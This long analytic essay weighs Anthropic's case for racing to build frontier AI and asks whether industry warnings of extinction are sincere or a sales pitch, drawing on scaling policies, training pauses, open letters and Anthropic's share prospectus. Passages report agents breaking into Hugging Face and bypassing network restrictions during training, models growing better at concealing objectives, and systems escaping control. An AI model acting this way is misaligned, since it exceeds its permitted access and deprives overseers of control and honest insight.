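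The claim that Anthropic must sell AI that replaces labour is the least examined of the four. Donations are unlikely to pay for frontier models, so a developer that wants to train them needs customers. That doesn't mean it has to replace those customers' employees. It could sell tools that help people work, which is how Anthropic described its near-term opportunity to investors. But if a rival earns more by selling complete replacements for workers, the careful developer will have to sell them too or fall behind, so competition will determine what it sells as well as how fast it builds.

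Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing human labour also contributes to the danger. If they are right, the example must include that risk too. Suppose the careful developer's sales speed up the loss of human influence and add 2 percentage points of risk. The favourable total then rises from 19 to 21 percent, and the bet fails even though the developer's research is as good as it hoped.

### Every competitor can make the same bet

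Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they didn't trust Google to control AGI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic because they didn't trust Altman. Each new company claimed to be more careful than the last and became another competitor.

The founders can't all be right that their own company is the most careful. Suppose five of them accept the figures in the favourable version of the example, so each expects to remove 4 points of risk by taking care and to add 3 by competing. If only the most careful company removes any, the total risk is 20 − 4 + (5 × 3), or 31 percent. Real companies' effects wouldn't add up so neatly, and several might take some useful care. Still, five founders can each honestly expect to reduce the risk slightly and together increase it a lot.

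Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, who build much the same AI anyway.

The belief that someone else would build it explains why a company would keep going while wanting everyone to stop. But a company racing for that reason should welcome a chance to end the race, even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's charter makes a promise of this kind, to stop competing with a careful rival. That promise makes sense only if OpenAI can recognise a rival as careful, and the founders of these companies started them because they couldn't see their rivals that way.

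The race argument also compares only two options, joining and staying out. A developer might instead spend its money and reputation campaigning for an international slowdown. Suppose this had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, and success would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent. The average risk would be 18.5 percent (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20), below the 19 percent from joining. Anthropic can reply that governments listen to it because it is at the frontier, and that it can campaign while it builds. If so, its campaigning is part of the case for its existence, and has to be serious enough to make up for how much the company speeds up the race.

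### Would others' wrongdoing excuse it?

Some critics reject the arithmetic altogether. In the online argument about Anthropic, one of them argued that nobody may race to build something that has a substantial chance of killing everyone, for the same reason that nobody may commit murder. In the critic's example, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

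A defender of plans like Anthropic's objected to the comparison with murder. Refraining from murder normally leaves the victim alive, but if one company stops building AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. He preferred the comparison with risky surgery, which Bostrom also uses. He also pointed out that few people expect a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

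The surgeon has the patient's consent, which AI developers lack. The nuclear comparison is closer, but a country's nuclear weapons protect it by deterring enemies from using theirs. A second dangerous AI doesn't deter the first from going wrong. It would help only if it could protect people from the first, or if its developer could use it to learn how to make such systems safe. Anthropic hopes for the latter, so its defence again depends on how much its research achieves.

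The critic also argued that the rule leads to better results, because people often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do and easily persuade themselves that their own case is exceptional. A general who is certain that war is inevitable, and asks only how to win it quickly, will never feel responsible for starting one. The invented figures give this objection some force. When an error of one or two points can reverse the answer, and the people making the calculation will become very rich if it favours building, a firm rule may well produce better decisions.

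On the other hand, a rule that only scrupulous people obey removes them from the field and leaves the others in it. The defender and the critic disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic withdrew, and neither could point to a precedent. The defender thought the withdrawal would hardly affect competitors. The critic thought it would shock the world, because companies don't close a multi-billion-dollar business over the possibility that it might cause human extinction, and employees elsewhere would start to ask why Anthropic had.

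Anthropic wrote in its constitution that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that it still took full responsibility for its own actions. It also acknowledged that many good and reasonable people disagree with its strategy. This is more candid than the usual defence. But if a company accepts responsibility for taking part in a race it regrets, it is fair to expect the company to show that it is trying to end that race.

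### The scaling policy

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It dropped this commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, as *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, February 2026) reported. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would continue development if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

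The change is consistent with the race argument. If a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to a careless one, it shouldn't promise to stop alone. But the change also removes some of the care that was supposed to justify Anthropic's presence. The company will be most reluctant to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is when everyone is most likely to cut corners. In the example, its care would remove fewer than 4 points of risk as rivals got closer.

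Anthropic's new policy includes a roadmap of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy. Outsiders can criticise the company if it misses these goals, which gives it a reason to try to meet them, though a weaker reason than a promise to stop would give.

Anthropic set a stricter standard in its 2023 text. It described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe and nobody should develop it, and wrote that the company should always act as if this scenario might be true until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Evan Hubinger's admission in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence does not sound like such evidence. Anthropic could answer that it is in an intermediate scenario, where safety is difficult but achievable with enough work. Some critics reply that even in that scenario, a 1 percent chance of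 failure would be too high to continue, and the 2023 text doesn't specify a chance of failure at which the company would stop.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

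OpenAI paused again in September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), an agent bypassed its network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that let them operate tools. It would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The same month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

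These decisions count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Both companies stopped work they had planned, without waiting for a law or a treaty, and OpenAI gave up a release that would have brought in revenue. Because idle chips and late products are expensive, the decisions also count against the accusation that the companies' concern is only talk.

The summer pauses are much weaker evidence that either company would give up its position. They lasted weeks and covered only some of the work. Most followed incidents that could have brought lawsuits or regulation, so an executive who cared only about profit might have ordered them too. Customers would also have had their own reasons to reject a model as disobedient as GPT-6.1 Astra. And since OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training, neither faced a closest rival moving at full speed.

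### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories had reached 1,224 by the time the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

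The signatories wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

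People who race only because others do would want such tools, so the statement supports their sincerity. But it committed them to little. None of them promised to work more slowly or to do anything if the government refused, and they could ask for the means to slow down later while going at full speed now. Fortune suggested that the careful and slightly vague wording might reflect the regulatory climate, since officials had just delayed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

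OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and he went further elsewhere. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had agreed on shared standards.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws called on the frontier labs to agree immediately on a pace of development, without waiting for the federal government. The lawmakers thought that slowing down together was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other, but the companies could still ask publicly for an exemption and publish the agreement they would sign if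 it were granted.

### Amodei's conditions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought more powerful agents might, within six to twelve months, create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

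He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently host independent evaluators, who would have employee-like access and report on whether the company followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

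Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators were the only step Anthropic would take on its own.

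That step is a real commitment, because it gives outsiders the means to embarrass the company, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself. The steps that would slow things down depend on rivals and governments, which is a serious weakness given Amodei's own timetable. If dangerous agents could arrive within a year, negotiations with China are unlikely to finish in time, and only steps that companies take alone are sure to happen soon enough.

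The condition about China repeats the race argument with countries in place of companies. A Chinese official can just as easily say that China must keep up because the Americans would be reckless or domineering if they won. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that “whoever wins AI wins”.

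Amodei's competitors were friendlier, but they promised less than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and on the evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse, but not from a system that escaped its developers' control before release.

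Karpf asked why anyone should let the leader of the race decide its speed. A slowdown could suit Anthropic, since a company in front keeps its advantage if everyone slows down together. But the leader also gives up the most by slowing down, and if Amodei had made the same proposal from last place, critics would have said he wanted time to catch up. We can't judge his sincerity from his company's position, but that position is a good reason to give the decision to somebody else, as he concedes by calling for legislation.

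### The November proposals

After Trump's refusal, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. Such a law would answer the charge better than any pause so far, because it would bind Anthropic while the company was ahead.

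In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei hardly argues for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

If Amodei is right that choices matter, a careful developer can make a large difference, and the race argument depends on this. But then he can't treat the speed of the race as beyond his company's influence. Anthropic chose to move to the front, and in February it chose to drop its promise to pause. Its rivals' behaviour helps to explain those choices and may justify some of them, but the company still has to defend each one by its likely effect on the risk.

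## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

The race argument can excuse a developer only if the developer believes the danger is real. Many critics think the companies' talk of extinction is advertising. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined a term that fits this suspicion, "criti-hype", for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A critic takes a company's claims about its technology at face value but predicts disaster where the company promised success. Readers come away frightened, but also convinced that the technology works.

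Vinsel was writing about outsiders, but the critics of 2026 think AI companies promote the frightening scenarios themselves. Richard Seymour made this case in the socialist magazine Jacobin, but the suspicion isn't confined to the left, since the Republican politicians JD Vance and Ted Cruz had made versions of it by the end of 2024. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone. He writes, “If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails.”

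It is a mistake to infer that AI can do office work from the claim that it could wipe out civilisation. A virus could also wipe out civilisation but can't do office work, and an AI that pursued its own goals would be a poor assistant. The warnings could still help sell AI, because an advertisement can persuade people without being logical.

The claim that AI will replace labour is a more direct sales pitch than the warning of extinction, because an employer can use it to estimate what AI is worth to him. If he pays a clerk $60,000 a year, he might pay up to $12,000 a year for a tool that lets her do a fifth more work, and almost $60,000 for a machine that does her whole job. He can't estimate the machine's value from a warning about extinction, though the warning may make him more willing to believe that it can do the job.

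### Sincere, useful or true

A company that sells burglar alarms profits from warning people about burglars. Its owner may believe the warnings, but his belief doesn't affect the number of burglaries. Similarly, a warning about AI can be sincere but false, and it can benefit the speaker whether or not it is sincere or true.

Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, “intentional or not”, but accepts that the risks may be real. Newport thinks the leaders of the AI companies are wrong but probably sincere. He guesses that people like Altman and Amodei hold an ideology of technological salvation and see themselves as prophets of a machine that will either heal the world or destroy it.

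The accusation of insincerity therefore needs evidence about what the speakers believe. An observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a reader first thinks that marketing and sincerity are equally likely. Seeing something that is ten times as likely from a sincere speaker as from one who is marketing should raise the reader's estimate of sincerity from 50 to 91 percent (10 ÷ 11).

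| Where to look | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is a product | Few warnings | Warnings begin when the speaker becomes afraid |
| Companies with the most AI to sell | Most of them warn | Only those with frightened leaders warn |
| As the company grows | The warnings continue for as long as they attract money | They change with the evidence, or pressure quietens them |
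| Regulation | The company wants weak rules, or rules that mainly burden its rivals | The company accepts rules that restrict it |
| Advertisements and share sales | Extinction features prominently | Extinction appears mostly where honesty or the law requires it |
| Employees | They say what suits the company | Some speak out even when it embarrasses the company |

### Before there was a product

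In a February 2015 post, about ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He had no chatbot to sell then, so the post is good evidence that he didn't invent his fears to promote ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that he had nothing to gain from voicing them, because a founder needs money and researchers long before he needs customers. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, already feared AI, so a public warning could have helped Altman find allies.

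Altman's later optimism has more than one possible explanation. A participant in an online discussion suggested that he had talked up extinction to win support for OpenAI and played it down once neglecting safety was more profitable. Altman had once compared humanity's position to that of bacteria on a machine's hands. But when a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if AI decided to take over, he answered mildly that society was already good at working with tools and institutions far more capable than one person.

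Altman may have become less afraid as he watched the models develop, or he may have remained afraid but listened to investors and lawyers who wanted him to sound reassuring. The participant's explanation also fits, but it implies that talk of extinction had stopped being useful to OpenAI. If frightening people still brought in money, Altman gave up doing it while his company's need for money was growing.

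Amodei also changed his emphasis, though less. In 2024 he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, which concentrated on what could go well, partly because he had a reputation as a doomer. By September 2026 he was predicting dangerous swarms of AI agents within a year. A salesman might vary his message like this to suit different audiences, but so might someone who thinks AI could turn out either very well or very badly.

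### The companies that play extinction down

Most leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell played down the danger of extinction or avoided the subject, when they should have spread fear if fear sold AI. In June 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *Wired* that he was “not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast”, and spoke of abundance for all eight billion people. Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI would astound everyone, and did not mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and avoided the question. Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang dismissed the danger more openly.

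Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. But at the end of 2024, Musk was the only leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet him in 2014 and brought several of Facebook's AI researchers to help persuade Musk to tone down his public statements. Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving suddenly into AI. Larry Page, by several accounts, privately believed that AI might kill everyone and dismissed efforts to prevent it as “sentimental nonsense”. He apparently believed in the danger but didn't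 warn the public, which is the reverse of what critics describe.

These examples count strongly against an industry-wide plot. They also make it doubtful that fear persuades the largest investors. Microsoft, whose chief executive wasn't worried about AGI, put $13 billion into OpenAI.

They are less informative about Anthropic and OpenAI, which had to attract attention and staff when they were small. Microsoft could sell AI to people who already used its software. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. For that to work, customers must believe that unsafe AI is a serious problem, so warnings are commercially useful to a safety-minded company in a way they are not to Microsoft.

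### Regulation and lost business

Some critics think the companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on advanced AI. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Their opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to win regulation by spreading fear. It also gives reason to doubt OpenAI's sincerity, since Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. He could reply that someone who wants a law needn't accept every draft. That reply becomes less convincing each time a company objects to a particular bill while praising regulation in general.

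Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly complain in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic presents itself as a supporter of strong oversight but has opposed independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm has occurred. Its objections to New York's RAISE Act give the complaint some support. Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 are evidence against it, because a speed limit on AI that improves itself would restrict Anthropic too. Anthropic would show its sincerity more strongly by supporting a bill with those limits after its lawyers had seen what compliance would cost.

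Anthropic has already lost business over a different set of limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the American government, which began when Anthropic refused to let officials use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk, which could also deter private customers.

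A company that cared only about sales would probably have given in. But the quarrel was about surveillance and weapons, and people can object to both without believing that AI might cause extinction. The quarrel is better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles than that its leaders hold this belief.

### Who the pitch is for

In Noah Smith's analogy, the door-to-door salesman fails because ordinary people don't want a microwave that may kill them. The American public does seem unimpressed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before most of them had heard much about extinction. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* lists growing hostility to AI among the reasons investors had to be nervous about the company's share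 sale.

The people who make AI commercials appear to share Smith's judgement. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Recent examples encourage viewers to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter, which suggests that advertisers don't think the prospect of extinction sells AI.

But the companies also need to please investors, who may like what the public hates. Anthropic's warnings did not put investors off. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company had hoped to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each and got $83, which helped it raise more than $107 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU identified the sellers as the company's seven founders, so they received nearly $2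 billion before costs.

That is a strong motive to say whatever attracts investors, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and investors would have rushed to buy into a company in any industry that grew at that rate. To show that fear raised Anthropic's valuation, a critic would need evidence such as a fund manager who paid more because of it, or a presentation in which Anthropic used the risk of extinction to justify the valuation.

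### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of “gambling with our lives”. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His post drew more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios. His colleague Evan Hubinger then publicly supported him, giving the estimate of more than 10 percent and admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

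Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares. The post would be very odd marketing, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, had just announced that the company didn't know how to do the most important part of the job. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

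Hubinger's post also made work harder for Anthropic's lawyers, who now had to avoid contradicting it when they described the risk of extinction to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how they might word this risk. The State of AI argued that for five years Anthropic had been able to use talk of extinction to stand out from its competitors, with little consequence, but would soon have to describe the risk in a legal document signed by its officers and directors.

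Researchers were resigning with similar warnings well before the share sale. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post with two earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its safety culture had “taken a backseat to shiny products”, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which got about a million views in two days. Coxon's warning in September differed from Sharma's mainly in how much attention it got.

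NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left before his Anthropic equity had vested. An employee who gives up shares shortly before they go on sale is unlikely to be exaggerating the danger to raise their price. Hubinger stayed, so he gave up less, but his statement risked embarrassing his employer.

The two men's conduct is good evidence that they believe what they say, but only indirect evidence about Amodei and the other executives. There is some private testimony about the founders. In about 2023, an employee of one of the leading AI companies told a journalist that he had discussed the question privately with nearly everyone relevant. He didn't think regulation or hype motivated them much, and said their concern was usually quite genuine. He was anonymous and talking about his own industry, so he could have been protecting it or deceiving himself. Still, a cynical executive would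 be most likely to reveal his cynicism in private, and the employee had heard little of it there.

None of this refutes Serazio's argument, because a company can benefit from its employees' fear without staging it. An investor may read a sincere resignation letter as proof that the product is powerful.

### The prospectus

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is mainly meant to sell shares, so it is a good place to check whether the company uses fear to sell. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 when Meta first sold shares. SpaceX's prospectus spent 38 of its more than 250 pages on risk.

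The length of Anthropic's risk section is less remarkable than it looks. Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't accused of endangering humanity, used 50,400 words to describe its own risks. Much of Anthropic's section covers commercial problems, such as its commitment to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power even if its customers leave.

The content is more unusual. Anthropic wrote that advanced systems could pose existential risks, particularly if people misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. In a passage that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it added that it tried to reduce such risks but could give no assurance of success. Nolan reports that Anthropic also said its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure their alignment.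 It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic expected economic disruption “similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude”. The company committed $200 million to work with governments on the effects. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that it also told investors AI could start a new era of progress, automate routine tasks and help to cure diseases such as cancer. The filing therefore contains both the warning and the promise, although greater disruption than before is a much weaker forecast than the end of human labour.

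### Why a legal warning is weak evidence of belief

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks, because listing them does a company very little harm, and investors who lose money may sue over a risk it left out.

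Amodei and Hubinger had already given numerical estimates of the danger in public, which was a particular reason to include it in the prospectus. Investors could have called the document misleading if it left out a danger that the company's own chief executive had described at a conference.

So the warning would probably have appeared whether or not the directors believed it. Suppose lawyers would insist on it in 95 of 100 cases where the directors believed it, and in 90 of 100 where they did not. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the directors believed the warning should then raise that estimate to only about 51 percent (95 ÷ 185).

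According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic mentioned concerns about existential risk “both within our organization” and among researchers, regulators and others. That is a factual claim, and the company could get into trouble if it were false. But it would be true even if Hubinger were the only person at Anthropic who worried. The phrase confirms that some employees are concerned, which their posts had already shown, but it doesn't commit the people who signed the document to sharing that concern.

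The prospectus also shows that the warnings create a legal risk for the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noticed that Anthropic listed its own public statements about the dangers of AI among the risks, because they “may be used against us in litigation”. If one of its models did serious harm, a victim's lawyer could quote Amodei to show that the company had known of the danger. An executive who used such warnings only as advertising would be giving evidence to people who might later sue him.

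### What Anthropic played down

Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the prospectus played down the danger “quite a lot”, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that the warnings are a sales pitch. In his reading, Anthropic treats alignment failures mostly as ordinary technical problems and plays down how much it would pay for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like any other business.

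If extinction were Anthropic's sales pitch, we would expect its executives to have wanted more about it in a document for prospective shareholders. The founders did write that anything as powerful as AI “can be used for ill as well as good”, and presented the company as a way to get the benefits while avoiding the dangers. The document also uses the term “Company Purpose”, which means developing AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count. This looks like an effort to sell safety, which requires some suggestion of danger but not a vivid picture of everyone dying.

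Mowshowitz's criticism supports a different charge of insincerity, that Anthropic told investors less than its leaders believe. “Could pose” accurately describes both a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-four risk, so an investor who read only that phrase could not tell which Amodei had in mind.

He also points out that Anthropic's central business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In its list of risks, Anthropic warned that this process could move faster than the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Investors could therefore read about the plan and its danger in the same document. This makes Anthropic's conduct harder to defend, but it hardly suggests that the company invented the danger.

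### Did the job warnings get quieter?

By May 2026, six months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman and Amodei had softened what they said about job losses. OpenAI did not plan to sell shares until 2027.

The timing fits the suspicion that advisers told the executives to sound less alarming, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that job losses are the sales pitch. If investors pay for the promise of lower wage bills, as Cory Doctorow argues, the executives should have talked more about job losses as the sale approached.

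Anthropic seems to have found a way to interest investors without threatening workers. In its prospectus, it valued knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year and promised to make the people who do that work more productive. Investors can look at the figure and imagine AI replacing those people, while workers can take comfort in the promise. The wording is careful, and Anthropic may benefit from the ambiguity. But someone who expects AI to help workers first and replace them later could honestly write both.

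Not everyone at Anthropic was careful about how their remarks might affect the share sale. In the month of the sale, Anthropic's Tao Lin predicted in an interview that nearly everyone on earth would become unemployable. Internal forecasts would be better evidence than public remarks. If Amodei's private estimate of job losses stayed the same while his public one fell, he softened his tone for appearances.

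### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Emily Bender complains that talk of a monster hides data theft and energy use. Her complaint doesn't depend on whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. Some critics add that the companies intend this effect. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues that fears of an AI apocalypse distract people from AI's present harms, as its promoters hope.

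Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much each danger worried them.

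The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. If extinction talk is meant to distract the public, it doesn't seem to work on individual readers, at least not straight away.

The result doesn't rule out other kinds of distraction. People answering a questionnaire can say they are very worried about both extinction and discrimination, but newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on fraud-detection software. Researchers would have to measure what journalists cover, what legislators pass and what funders support to find out whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other subjects. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect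 of months of news like that of autumn 2026.

Politics in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that concern about extinction competes with concern about unemployment. The coalition behind the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* included both unions and campaigners against superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders has appealed to both fears in the same campaign. But these people wanted to talk about workers anyway, and a company's lobbyists may have other priorities.

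Chakravorti gives the critics better support. He compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam. The register includes harms to a Polish doctor whose skills declined because he relied too much on an algorithm, and to a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in its prospectus and didn't mention the loss of skills. Chakravorti found that Anthropic presented even job displacement only as a possible cost to itself.

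That is partly because securities law protects investors, so the company's prospectus had to describe harm to other people only where it might reduce the value of the shares, as extinction clearly would and a moderator's nightmares usually would not. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document covering the harm its products do to everyone else, who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic could do this without withdrawing any of its warnings about extinction.
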